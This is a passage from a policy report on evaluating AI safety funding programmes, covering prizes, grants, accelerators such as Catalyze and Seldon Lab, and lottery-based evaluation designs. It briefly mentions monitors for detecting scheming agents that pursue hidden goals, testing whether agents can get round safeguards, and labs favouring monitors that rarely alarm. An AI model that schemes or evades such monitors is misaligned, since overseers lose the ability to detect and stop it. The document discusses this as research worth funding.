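General-purpose AI would probably have found many such flaws without a prize. In early 2026, according to AWS, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found and validated more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company may have learned something from the contest, which it had supported with credits. Still, the argument that led ARIA to cancel its £18 million award applies here too, because some of what DARPA paid for was about to arrive anyway. The contest probably brought it forward, perhaps by a year, and added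 a set of tools that anyone can use. The finalists, who are not neutral judges, told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools are much cheaper to run than the big laboratories' models.

### Outputs, adoption and lower risk

Apollo Research's project for the AI Safety Fund is to build monitors that detect scheming (an AI agent's pursuit of hidden goals) without looking inside the model. A working monitor would be an output, and a developer's use of it on its own agents would be adoption. The monitor would lower risk if it caught an agent that other checks had missed and the developer then stopped that agent.

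The published record for the AI Safety Fund, the systemic safety grants and the Alignment Project shows which projects were chosen, but not what they produced. For the Challenge Fund, the AI Assurance Innovation Fund and ARIA's cyber security call, it does not show even which projects were chosen. This is partly because research that began in 2025 may not have produced much by 2026. Funders could still publish a page for each project listing its papers, its code and any developers using them. AISI already requires progress reports from Challenge Fund winners, so much of the work for their pages would already be done.

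The AI Cyber Challenge has produced evidence of outputs, some evidence of adoption, and early evidence on risk, in the form of flaws that maintainers have fixed. A fix prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, and only for users who install the update. Nobody has estimated how many of the fixed flaws meet both conditions. Attackers can also download the seven systems, and they can exploit a flaw without writing a patch or persuading a hospital to install it.

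## Accelerators and incubators for AI safety startups

Grants and prizes pay for a piece of work, while accelerators and incubators also try to change how founders run their companies. Economists who compared startups in accelerators with similar startups outside them found that the best programmes help a lot, but many others may do harm. For programmes that specialise in AI safety, nearly all the evidence comes from the people who run them and the founders they helped.

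### What founders pay and what they might get

An accelerator might help a startup by providing cash, teaching or contacts. Being chosen might also help, if investors treat it as a sign of quality. But an accelerator that chooses well will have successful alumni even if it does nothing for them.

Accelerators usually take shares in the companies they admit. *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) reports that around 2012 a typical American accelerator invested $15,000 to $20,000 in return for 6% to 8% of the company. Ignoring this small investment and the three months of the founders' time, founders who give up 7% break even if the programme makes their company about 7.5% more valuable (1 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.075). An effective programme should easily add more than that, but founders are worse off if it adds nothing.

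### Cash with and without teaching

The Chilean government launched Start-Up Chile in 2010 to attract founders from around the world. Each cohort of about 100 startups moves to Chile for six months. Each startup receives roughly $40,000 and shared office space, and the programme takes no shares. From the fourth cohort on, some participants also won places in what Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee call the entrepreneurship school (*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, 2017). Founders in the school met monthly for half an hour with staff, other founders and industry experts to set goals and account for their progress. The school also gave them introductions and advertised them on the programme's website.

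Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee could therefore use regression discontinuity to estimate the effects of cash and teaching separately, with a different cut-off for each. Outside judges had ranked 3,258 applicants to seven cohorts, and 616 of those applicants took part. Later, 276 participants pitched for a place in the school and 59 got in, usually with a score of at least 3.6.

Neither cut-off was strict, so the researchers had to scale up the gap between firms on either side. Scoring 3.6 or more raised a firm's chance of entering the school by 52 percentage points. If firms just above the line were 11 points more likely to raise money later, the effect on a firm that got in because of its score would be:

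11 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 21 percentage points

The school's estimated effect was 21 points. The school also raised average capital from $37,000 to $112,000 and the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8, but had no clear effect on survival. Cash and an office without the school made no measurable difference to any of these outcomes.

The finding about cash is weaker than it sounds, because firms just above the main programme's cut-off were only about 17 percentage points more likely to take part than firms just below it. If taking part raised a firm's chance of getting investment by five percentage points, the difference at the cut-off would be less than one point (5 × 0.17), which could easily go undetected. The American energy grants that Howell studied did help young firms, but they were worth up to $150,000 and paid for prototypes. Larger grants for a specific purpose may therefore help even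 if $40,000 for general use does not.

It is also hard to say how much of the school's effect came from teaching. Founders could apply only two months into a six-month programme, so they probably had about four of the monthly meetings. It would be remarkable if those meetings alone tripled the money a firm raised. Publicity, introductions and the distinction of winning a place may explain part of the gain. The sample was small too, and leaving out a single firm was enough to make two of the six main results statistically insignificant. (Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board at the time.)

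### Firms that almost got in

Three leading American accelerators gave Hallen and colleagues confidential lists of the startups they had almost accepted into four cohorts in 2011 and 2012. Of more than 3,100 applicants, the accelerators accepted 45 and rejected another 217 late in the process, generally after interviews. One director described a meeting of seven and a half hours to choose the last companies.

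The accelerators had not ranked the near-misses, so the researchers could not use regression discontinuity. Instead they estimated each startup's chance of acceptance from its web traffic and its founders' backgrounds, and gave more weight to startups whose result was a surprise. An accepted startup with an estimated chance of 20% counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), while one with a chance of 80% counts 1.25 times. This makes the two groups more alike, and the researchers then compared how they had done by mid-2014. They labelled each cohort with a letter for the accelerator and the year:

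| Effect of taking part | B, 2012 | E, 2012 | X, 2012 | E, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still operating, or bought by another company | +26 points | +32 points | +35 points | +21 points |
| More than ten employees, among firms still operating and not bought | +75 points | +31 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Money raised after the programme | +171% | +47% | +47% | No clear effect |
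| Web traffic after one year | +917% | +705% | +88% | −33% |

The accelerators also seem to speed up fundraising. In the three 2012 cohorts, participants were at least six times as likely as applicants who narrowly missed admission to reach $500,000 of funding in any given month.

These effects are large enough to be somewhat suspicious. Accelerator directors regarded the near-misses as almost indistinguishable from the firms they accepted, but startups whose founders had previously raised venture capital had a 69% chance of acceptance, compared with 14% for other startups. The weighting corrects for that difference, but not for anything the directors noticed in interviews that the researchers could not see.

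The estimates are also less precise than they look. An average cohort had only 11 accepted firms, so one very successful firm could greatly change the result. When the researchers calculated their margins of error, they treated all the participants in a cohort as one cluster. Each effect therefore depends on a single cluster of treated firms, which can make the margins far too narrow. Chance may explain why accelerator E appeared to reduce web traffic one year and multiply it by eight the next, although its directors thought the programme had improved. The percentages for money raised probably have the same weakness as the 15% in the study of the FCA's sandbox, because many young firms raise nothing.

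Hallen and colleagues doubt that accelerators work mainly because investors rely on the accelerator's name. If they did, unknown founders should gain most, but founders who had started a company before gained more. This comparison is a sensible test of whether the name helps, but a poor test of whether the accelerator's contacts help, since an experienced founder may make better use of an introduction to an investor. Participants were more likely to leave other jobs and work on the startup full time, but this did not explain the gains.

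The researchers base their explanation on about 70 interviews at eight accelerators. Founders consulted many mentors, customers and fellow founders within a few weeks, often before committing to a plan. This helped them find better ideas and drop some bad ones before spending months on them.

### When closing a company is a success

An accelerator can also help by persuading founders to close startups that would fail anyway. For example, if such a startup closes after spending £200,000 over one year instead of £1 million over four, its investors save £800,000 and its founders save three years.

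In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, Yu compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that did not join one. The accelerated companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money. Yu concludes that accelerators give founders an early and fairly accurate idea of their chances. The higher closure rate could also mean that accelerators harm companies or prefer risky ones. The smaller sums raised by the companies that closed fit Yu's explanation better, but not conclusively, because a company damaged by a bad programme would also struggle to raise money.

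The effect on survival was positive in the American near-miss study, unclear in Chile and negative in Yu's study. Differences between the programmes could explain this, because accelerators that accept 1.5% of applicants have few hopeless companies to close. These mixed results make the survival rate of an accelerator's companies almost useless as a measure of its quality.

Early feedback has another problem for AI safety startups, because investors and mentors mostly judge whether a product will sell. A programme that relied on their advice might close the projects with the strongest case for public support, such as free tests for dangerous AI behaviour.

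*Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026) found that most accelerators had a negative effect on startups, while a few produced very large gains. The study assessed 329 accelerators using data on about 750,000 American startups. It adapted a method that education researchers use to judge teachers, which compares pupils' results with what their backgrounds would predict. According to NYU Stern's summary of the research, *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value*, 60% to 80% of programmes did worse than no accelerator. Selection may explain some of this, if founders whose poor prospects don't show up in the data end up in weak programmes. Hegde also founded Endless Frontier Labs, one of the accelerators the summary names among the best.

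The Strategic Management Society's *Want Your Startup to Grow?* describes a study of 8,580 startups in 408 accelerators worldwide, which found that startups that completed a programme did better on average than those that had never been in one. Counting only startups that finish overstates the benefit of accelerators, since failing startups are more likely to drop out. But the average effect could be positive even if most programmes do harm. If seven programmes in ten reduce each startup's value by £100,000 and the other three increase it by £500,000, the average effect is a gain of £80,000.

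### Catalyze's pilot and its own targets

Catalyze, the London incubator, set measurable targets before it began, which makes it easier to judge than most. In 2023 it proposed a three-month programme for up to 20 people, at a cost of $635,000, to create new AI safety research organisations. Almost half the budget was for housing participants in London and paying them a modest allowance. By mid-2024 Catalyze had raised only about $130,000 towards an adjusted version. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and included 11 organisations. The table sets some of the original targets beside the results it posted a few months later:

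| Target set in 2023 | Result reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of organisations each raise over $1m within a year | Three examples: $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 |
| At least three in five participants find a co-founder and still work with them four months later | No overall figure |
| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | 85% thought their time in the second phase at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done |
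| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading conferences | Not yet due |

Four of the 11 organisations would have had to raise more than $1 million to meet the first target. Luthien, which raised the most of the three examples, had raised less than $200,000. Catalyze reported these sums well before the year ended in February 2026, so they suggest a slow start but do not prove that it missed the target.

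The target may also have been a bad one, because most of the organisations were not trying to reach it. Of the nine that said how much they wanted when Catalyze introduced them, only TamperSec was looking for more than $1 million. Luthien wanted $500,000 and had raised 38% of that. Wiser Human, which tests whether AI agents can get round safeguards, wanted $400,000 and had raised about 4%. These percentages are a better guide than the target to whether each organisation could carry out its plan.

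Matching co-founders seems to have been difficult, since at least seven of the 11 organisations named a single founder when the pilot ended. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, who had each been planning to automate safety research, did form a partnership and founded Coordinal Research. Mehta says he cannot imagine it existing without Catalyze. Thibodeau had described his own project as a for-profit company, while Coordinal is a non-profit. Both had already chosen the problem they worked on, so Catalyze did not change that, but it probably changed who they worked with and the legal form of their organisation.

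Participants estimated that the programme had brought their plans forward by about 11 months on average, which would matter a lot in such a fast-moving field. However, it is very hard for them to guess what they would have done without it. They may also have overestimated its effect, because they had just given up three months for it and wanted to think it was worthwhile, and some were hoping for money from Catalyze's network of funders.

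The pilot contributed more to some organisations than to others. TamperSec's founder had been working full time on its tamper-proof box since September 2024, two months before the pilot began. Luthien's founder had been an engineer at Meta and Amazon and had taken part in an AI safety research training programme, but he says he knew nothing about building an organisation before Catalyze. It is therefore more plausible that the teaching helped him.

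### Seldon Lab and the question of credit

Seldon Labs, a for-profit company, runs the Seldon Lab accelerator in San Francisco and invests in the startups it teaches. It has received money from private investors and $53,000 from a charitable fund. It helps founders choose a problem, find their first customers and raise money. Its fundraising page does not list how much it invests in each startup or what share it takes in return.

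Seldon's first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon claims that the batch raised more than $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. For the second batch, from January to April 2026, it planned to take five to ten teams. Six were due to present to investors at its demo day on 16 April. The invitation still gave the first batch's total as more than $10 million, so either the companies had raised little more or Seldon had not updated the figure.

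On the fundraising page, Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked what Seldon's counterfactual impact on the first batch had been. Esben Kran, one of Seldon's founders, replied that it had brought the companies at least $565,000 of direct investment they would not otherwise have received. That is less than 6% of the $10 million. Even the $565,000 could be too high, because a startup with more willing investors than it needs can replace one with another.

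Kran also claimed that Seldon had made Workshop Labs' funding round possible, and said the company had independently reported this. If so, the true effect could be much greater than $565,000. Workshop Labs is well placed to know, though companies have reason to give their backers generous credit.

Seldon's other help is harder to value. Kran said that Seldon had advised on products and hiring, and had blocked a "predatory" investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. That estimate can't be checked, but keeping out a bad investor could matter more than a small cheque. In the same reply, Kran acknowledged that Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategic direction because the founders had strong opinions, though he did mention changes to more viable business models. On his account, Seldon probably influenced how the companies made money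 more than which dangers they worked on.

Kran said that Seldon's impact seemed "radically higher" than that of an equivalent non-profit accelerator, because its companies could reach more people. He gave no comparison to support this. A contract with Anthropic is better evidence than a funding round that a product is useful, but it does not show whether the product makes AI safer or just more capable.

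### Security programmes

Seldon and Catalyze are small and new, but cyber security has had similar programmes for longer. CyberASAP (2026), a British accelerator that works with government, universities and investors, helps academics turn research into products. Its alumni have raised more than £47.4 million and registered more than 42 companies. It starts earlier than most accelerators, with researchers who may not have a company yet. The best case for its impact would therefore be that some of them would otherwise have stayed in research, though these totals can't show how many.

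CyberASAP also counts joining another accelerator or winning a government grant as a success. Either may be a sensible next step for a young company, but neither is evidence that anyone wants its product. If every programme counted entry to the next one as a success, a startup could be recorded as successful for years without having a customer.

Startups often have several supporters, so the same success can appear in several annual reports. Mindgard, an AI security company that came out of Lancaster University, raised £3 million in its first large round. Besides two of the investors, the university lists six supporters: programmes run by Nvidia and Microsoft, the innovation company Plexal, Innovate UK, the university itself and a research council's fund. If all six counted the round in full, their reported totals would include £18 million for a £3 million round.

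An AI safety startup's success can be hard to credit to any one programme. Luthien was in Catalyze's pilot and then in Seldon's second batch, which shows it was still active in April 2026, more than a year after the pilot ended. Either programme could claim credit for its survival. TamperSec lists four backers, including Catalyze and Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people form startups. Entrepreneur First supported it through def/acc ("defensive acceleration"), a programme based on speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. TamperSec fits that idea well, but its founder had already chosen to build a protective device before joining Catalyze, and may have done so before joining def/acc too. If so, the defensive theme helped to select the company but didn't change its direction.

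### Drift

Seldon lists as a risk that some of its companies will "drift away from safety-critical problems" despite its guidance. It expects these companies would still build tools close to AI security, but with less effect on the risks it cares about most. Catalyze worried that an organisation it helped to start might end up making AI more capable.

A larger market can draw a safety startup away from its mission, as an example with invented figures shows. A startup has a way to detect AI agents that hide their aims. Five AI laboratories might each pay $200,000 a year for it, a market of $1 million. The same engineers could instead build a chatbot filter and sell it to 500 banks at $40,000 a year each, a market of $20 million. Investors hoping for a large return will prefer the filter, and a founder with nine months of cash may have to agree. The company can abandon its mission without ever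 deciding to, by promising banks one new feature after another until four of its five engineers are working on filters.

An accelerator that owns shares would profit from this change, and its teaching could encourage it even if nobody intended that. If accelerators help founders mainly by having them talk to dozens of advisers in a few weeks, a lot depends on who the advisers are, and those who have sold business software will mostly explain how to do that. NYU Stern warns that accelerators in general can push startups towards short-term goals.

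Selling to AI laboratories carries a different risk. A laboratory may prefer a monitor that raises few alarms, since every alarm takes time to investigate and could delay a release. A startup with only five possible customers has a strong reason not to annoy any of them, so it could make its product less useful even while working on the problem it started with.

On the other hand, a safety tool only protects people if someone uses it. Paying customers quickly find out whether a safety method is too slow, too expensive or useless outside a laboratory. Luthien could hardly build oversight software for companies without working closely with some of them, and in Singapore, access to a real chatbot exposed gaps in PRISM Eval's tool. Revenue can also make a startup less dependent on a few charitable donors, which matters because non-profits can also drift towards whatever their donors currently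 find interesting.

Commercial pressure therefore seems most likely to improve products whose failure would hurt the customer, such as a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from revealing account details. These products also need public support least. When most of the harm would fall on outsiders, the customer may be satisfied with a product that only looks reassuring.

A company can change its method and still work on the same danger, so a change of product is not always drift. An accelerator that held companies to their original plans, as the second phase of the American energy grants did, would also prevent the changes of mind that make good accelerators useful.

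Both programmes try to protect a startup's mission through its legal structure and choice of investors. Catalyze proposed helping founders write charters and vet investors and board members. Seldon says it helped its first companies become public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where many American startups register, generally only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose. The structure therefore protects founders who want to turn down a profitable but harmful deal, but does little if founders and investors both want the deal.

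## How to test whether a programme changed what was built

Nobody followed similar companies for comparison with those that Seldon and Catalyze helped, and AI sandboxes lack such comparisons too. In CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note based partly on a Brussels workshop, one contributor objects to calling sandboxes laboratories because they typically have no research question or hypothesis. Others point out that there is little robust economic analysis of what participants gain, and want organisers to set the criteria for success at the start.

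In *Learning from Practice* (2025), CIPL, a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, also asks regulators to state a sandbox's objectives and expected outcomes. But it leaves the measurable success criteria to the participating companies, which have little reason to choose criteria they might not meet.

### A plan for one programme

Suppose a funder wants more startups to work on preventing loss of control of AI. It will give 12 startups £250,000 each, and it expects 44 applicants, as many as Spain's sandbox had for its 12 places. It could evaluate the programme like this:

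1. Before applications open, the funder writes down the effect it wants in terms that an outsider can check. For example, more of the funded firms should, within two years, have built a tool against loss of control that another organisation uses. The funder posts this in a public registry, along with the analysis it intends to run.
2. Every applicant records what it will build over the next two years with the grant and without it, and how many engineers will work on each product. An independent evaluator collects these plans and does not show them to the assessors.
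3. The funder keeps all the scores and all the rejected applications. Every applicant agrees to answer questions later, whatever the decision.
4. The funder chooses a comparison before it knows who has won. A lottery among borderline applicants is best. Otherwise it can use regression discontinuity or difference-in-differences.
5. The evaluator contacts all 44 firms, including any that have closed, after six months and then after one, two, three and five years.
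6. The evaluator publishes the results on a date fixed in advance, including tools that did not work and companies that went on to do something else.

Applicants write more honest plans when the assessors won't see them, because a pessimistic forecast can no longer help an applicant win. The evaluator can also compare each plan with what the company was telling investors and the jobs it was advertising in the same month.

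Rejected firms have little reason to answer surveys, so the funder should pay them. At an invented rate of £500 per interview, five interviews with each of the 44 firms would cost £110,000, less than 4% of the £3 million in grants. The money is well spent, because missing answers can ruin the comparison. Suppose only 20 of the 32 rejected firms reply, and five of those have built the kind of tool the funder wanted. The success rate among rejected firms could then be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 12 built one, to 53%, if all of them did.

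Companies will worry about having their failures published, so the funder should settle the terms of publication before the work starts. The CybeRights Center note describes failures as especially valuable because they reveal which safeguards and assumptions fail in real use. The evaluator could describe a method and why it failed without naming the company, though in such a small field readers may guess which company it was.

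### What 12 companies can show

Even a well-planned evaluation will miss most effects if it covers only 12 supported firms. Suppose, generously, that the funder picked its 12 at random from the 44, so that there is no selection bias. The smallest effect the evaluation can reliably detect is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the share of firms that would succeed without the programme, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing an effect that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the evaluation 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it is real. If 40% of firms would succeed anyway, then:

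2.8 × √( 0.4 × 0.6 × (1/12 + 1/32) ) ≈ 0.46

The programme would have to raise the success rate by 46 percentage points, from 40% to 86%. For comparison, the American energy grants, which count as a success, raised firms' chance of getting venture capital by nine points. (The formula is an approximation, and an exact test on so few firms would be a little less sensitive.)

Suppose the true effect is 15 points, which would be a good result for most programmes. The evaluation would miss it about 85% of the time. With groups this small, only a gap of more than 32 points counts as statistically significant, so when the evaluation did find an effect, the estimate would be at least twice the true one. If many small programmes ran such evaluations and only the encouraging results were published, readers would think these programmes worked far better than they do.

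To detect an effect of d with two groups of equal size, each group needs:

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a 15-point difference, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.0225 ≈ 167, or about 170 firms in each group. A programme that admits 12 firms a year would take 14 years to admit that many.

An evaluator can learn more from each firm by scoring the outcome on a scale rather than as yes or no, and by measuring every firm before selection as well as afterwards. If the two measurements correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half of the random variation in the second (0.7² = 0.49), so the evaluation needs about half as many firms.

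A larger sample does not reduce selection bias. If a funder compared 1,000 carefully chosen winners with 1,000 rejected firms, its estimate of the programme's effect would be precise but could still be wrong.

### Drawing lots near the funding line

A lottery removes selection bias because chance alone decides who gets the money. Assessors can still decide most applications. In the programme for 12 startups, they might fund four clear favourites and turn down the 20 weakest applicants, then draw the other eight winners from the remaining 20. The evaluator would compare those eight with the 12 that lost the draw.

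The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants partly by lottery since 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and a draw decides which of the roughly 60% that pass get funded. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants has risen by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round. The Academy introduced the draw mainly to make the process simpler and more transparent, but it also produces a group of good applicants who missed out by chance. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because grants last up to two years, so three years was too short to judge what the research produced.

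A lottery does not solve the problem of small samples, and may make it worse by leaving out the clear winners and losers. With eight firms in one group and 12 in the other, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 63 percentage points, but a programme starting from 40% can achieve a rise of at most 60.

In 2013, New Zealand's health research funder began awarding some grants by lottery after peer review. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compared winners and losers of the draw, but it included only 88 researchers, followed for an average of 3.8 years. If half of them won and 40% of the losers succeeded on a yes-or-no measure, a study of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 29 percentage points or more.

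### A lottery for $34 million

A business plan competition in Nigeria was big enough to avoid this problem. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, studied its first year, when almost 24,000 people applied for grants to start or expand a business. Assessors chose 2,400 semifinalists. The organisers gave grants to the 480 with the best plans, nationally or in their region, and dropped the plans that scored below 30. McKenzie, a World Bank economist, then drew winners at random from the remaining 1,841. After a few disqualifications and replacements, he had 729 winners to compare with 1,112 firms that had lost the draw. Winners received about $50,000 on average, in four instalments.

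| | Losers of the draw after three years | Effect of winning after three years | Effect of winning after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures: running a business | 54% | +37 points | +24 points |
| New ventures: ten or more workers | 11% | +23 points | +11 points |
| Existing firms: running a business | 76% | +20 points | +10 points |
| Existing firms: ten or more workers | 17% | +21 points | +13 points |

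The effects were smaller after five years, when Nigeria was in a deep recession. Winners bought more equipment and hired more people, but they did not gain more mentors, business contacts or self-confidence, and winning made little difference to how many got loans or outside investment. As with the American energy grants, most of the effect seems to have come from the money itself.

These effects are weak evidence of how much a grant would help an AI safety startup. Many of the Nigerian winners were setting up poultry farms, workshops or computer services in a country where hardly any young firm could get a bank loan. The trial also measured how much firms grew much better than it measured what they chose to build. Winners introduced more new products and processes, but most of these were already available elsewhere.

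The methods carry over better. The organisers disqualified 13 winners and instead gave grants to nine firms that had lost the draw. McKenzie still grouped every firm by its result in the draw, because the organisers had not chosen those nine at random and counting them as winners would have reintroduced selection bias. Winners were more likely than losers to answer the third survey (87% against 80.5%), so he tested the worst case, in which every missing winner had closed and every missing loser was still open. Even then, winning increased the chances of running a business and of having more than ten workers.

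He supplemented what the firms told him with headcounts by interviewers who visited them. Most winners reported more workers to the programme, which made its later payments conditional on hiring, than to an independent survey. The interviewers found about three times as many people at work at the winners' new ventures as at the losers'.

McKenzie registered his analysis plan before the first survey began. The plan did not include the threshold of ten workers, which features prominently in the results. He admits this and reports that other thresholds would have given similar results. Readers can check the results against the plan only because he published it.

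### Are lotteries unfair, or wasteful?

When assessors can barely tell two applicants apart, the decision already depends partly on luck, such as which assessor read which plan. A draw at least gives both the same chance, though a founder who has spent weeks on an application may feel cheated to lose that way. The British Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that rejected applicants accept the result of a draw more readily, but the chief executive is not a neutral source because the Academy runs a lottery itself.

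A lottery does not make the earlier stages of selection fair. The UK's environmental research funder, NERC (2025), found that awards were biased against some minority groups in both its partly random scheme and its earlier schemes. At the British Academy, researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. The two-point gap between applications and awards stayed the same, so the rise in awards seems to come from the rise in applications. A draw cannot favour anyone, so the remaining gap is due either to chance or to the quality check before the draw.

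The Nigerian organisers did not tell applicants about the draw and planned to mention it only if someone complained. A public funder should announce the draw, but investors will then know that winners were partly lucky and may treat the award as weaker evidence of quality. The lottery would therefore measure the effect of the money and advice but miss some of the benefit of being chosen on merit.

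Another way to make a lottery more acceptable is to promise the losers a place a year later, so that the draw decides only who goes first. This suits sandboxes and accelerators, which can take in a new group every year. But the comparison ends after 12 months, before most companies have finished a product.

Evidence from Nigeria suggests that project quality, the other common concern about lotteries, may suffer only slightly. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges' scores for more than 2,100 entrants with how their firms were doing three years later. The scores did not predict survival, jobs, sales or profits. Machine learning with 566 predictors did little better than simple models based on facts such as the founder's age. Even the best models identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth.

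This supports a lottery among shortlisted applicants, but not among all applicants, because these entrants had all passed a first round of scoring. Some other studies, including one of a competition in Ghana, have found that judges' scores predict success to some extent. Assessors may also be better at judging whether a safety test is technically sound than at predicting which business will grow.

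Even if the scores are useful, a lottery among borderline applicants sacrifices little. Suppose the assessors' eight favourites among the 20 borderline applicants each have a 45% chance of success, and the other 12 each have a 37% chance. Eight chosen at random would have an average chance of about 40%, so the lottery would produce about 0.4 fewer successful projects per round. The loss might be smaller, since the favourites may also be the firms most likely to find money elsewhere. The draw should exclude any project that assessors think could do harm, however well it scores on other criteria.

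### Measuring direction

The Nigerian researchers could count workers, but a funder that wants companies to work on different problems needs other measures. All of them are open to gaming:

| Measure | What the evaluator does | How to game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the plan | Compares engineers' time on each danger with the plan made before selection | Plan for less safety work than intended, so that the company appears to change | Check the plan against job adverts and pitches to investors |
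| Blind rating | Asks safety experts to rate products without knowing who funded them | Describe an ordinary product in the language of safety | The evaluator tries the product and writes the description |
| What rejected firms built | Looks for each rejected idea among later products | Stop looking early and count silence as failure | Use an outside evaluator and report the best and worst cases |
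| Use by outsiders | Asks other organisations whether they use the tool | Give away trials, or automate downloads | Ask users what they did differently because of a result |
| Faults found and fixed | Counts serious faults that developers repaired | Report trivial faults, or split one fault into several | Someone else grades the faults and merges duplicates |

An evaluator has to compare changes in funded firms' plans with changes at rejected firms, because the whole field may be moving. Suppose that before selection both groups planned to spend 20% of their engineers' time on loss of control. Two years later, the funded firms spend 50% and the rejected ones 35%. The programme's effect is 15 percentage points, and the other 15 points of the funded firms' increase reflect growing interest across the field. A company can also appear to move in the wrong direction for a good reason, such as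 discovering that its original method does not work, so the evaluator should record changes in the danger a company addresses separately from changes in its product.

Blind rating is the best of these measures if a funder cares about how useful a product is as well as its subject. But there are so few AI safety startups that an expert may recognise a product from a two-sentence description. The evaluator can test for this by asking the raters to guess which products had funding. If they guess right much more often than chance, the rating was not blind. Two experts should also rate each product separately, and if they often disagree, the ratings will be too unreliable to detect a modest effect.

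What rejected firms built is the best evidence of what would have happened without the grant. If 15 of the 32 rejected firms go ahead with the project they proposed, many of the funded firms would probably have done so too.

Counting the faults a tool finds makes it look less useful if only careful developers use it, because their systems contain fewer faults. Measuring adoption can also mislead, because a developer may prefer a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. If a tool is heavily used but leads to no repairs, an evaluator should check whether it is finding anything.

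The funder should choose one main measure in advance. If the programme had no effect and the funder tests five independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). McKenzie reduced this risk by combining related results into indexes.

### Combining small programmes

Few funders will ever support 170 AI safety startups, but several could combine their results. If ten programmes each chose 12 firms at random from 44 applicants, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 46 points for a single programme to about 15 for all ten combined. If each programme filled only eight of its 12 places by lottery, detecting an effect of that size would take about 18 rounds, which six funders could complete in three years by each running one round a year.

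The evaluator has to compare funded and rejected applicants within each programme, then average the differences across programmes. Suppose one programme funds 10 of 50 weak applicants, and another funds 40 of 50 strong ones. The weak firms succeed 20% of the time and the strong ones 60%, with or without a grant. If the evaluator pools all the applicants, 52% of the funded firms succeed against 28% of the rest, a gap of 24 points even though neither programme had any effect.

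To pool their results, funders would have to ask the same questions on the same dates and agree on what counts as success. They should also combine only similar programmes. A useful accelerator and a harmful one might average out to no effect, and a sandbox that offers legal advice has little in common with a grant for a prototype. Pooled samples can still be small. McKenzie mentions two earlier studies that combined business plan competitions from several countries, and each had fewer than 40 winners of cash prizes.

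### Effects on the firms that lost

Displacement makes a programme look better than it is. The programme can also look worse than it is if a funded startup helps rejected firms, for example by publishing a free tool that they build on.

McKenzie tested for displacement by checking whether firms that lost the draw did worse when more winners were in their state and industry. They did not, and winners were no more likely than losers to have cut their prices. But the firms he studied were spread across many industries in a country of 170 million people. AI safety startups compete for the same engineers in a few cities, and for a handful of AI laboratories as customers, so the risk of displacement is much greater.

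One solution would be for a funder to support a third of the good applicants in some cities and two thirds in others, then see whether rejected firms do worse where more of their rivals won. There are probably too few startups for a single funder to do this, but a group of funders might manage it over several years. In the meantime, the evaluator can ask rejected firms whether they lost staff or customers to funded ones, and check the answers about staff against employees' public career histories.

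It also helps to ask laboratories which dangers they now test for that they did not test for before. Counting a funded firm's users can overstate progress. If a laboratory replaces a rejected firm's monitor with a funded firm's equally good one, the funded firm has gained a user but the laboratory is no safer.

### When AI changes faster than the evaluation

A three-year study of AI safety tools may cover tools for models that nobody uses any more, but stopping early can be just as misleading. In Nigeria, the typical winner had received only about half the money by the first survey, after one year. At that point, winners with new ventures were only two percentage points more likely than losers to have ten or more workers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After two years the gap was 29 points.

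Regular follow-ups let a funder learn from early results without treating them as final. After six months, the evaluator can see whether funded firms hired the engineers they planned to and whether their prototypes work. After a year or two, outsiders should be using the tools. At each follow-up, the evaluator should also run the tools on the newest models, since a tool that works only on models from its first year has little lasting value.

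The evaluator should record when each firm reached a goal as well as whether it did. Better AI coding tools may soon let rejected firms catch up with funded ones. If the evaluator ignored timing, a grant that brought a product forward by a year would then seem to have made no difference.

A funder can use some findings in its next round even if every tool from the first one is obsolete. For example, whether £250,000 persuades a company to work on a different danger depends on founders, investors and the cost of hiring engineers, which probably change more slowly than AI models do. This is also a reason to keep tracking the firms. McKenzie and Okunogbe (2023), in *Long-term impacts of winning a Business Plan Competition*, registered a plan to find the Nigerian applicants again 11 years after they applied, and to check how much tax they were paying and whether they had moved abroad.
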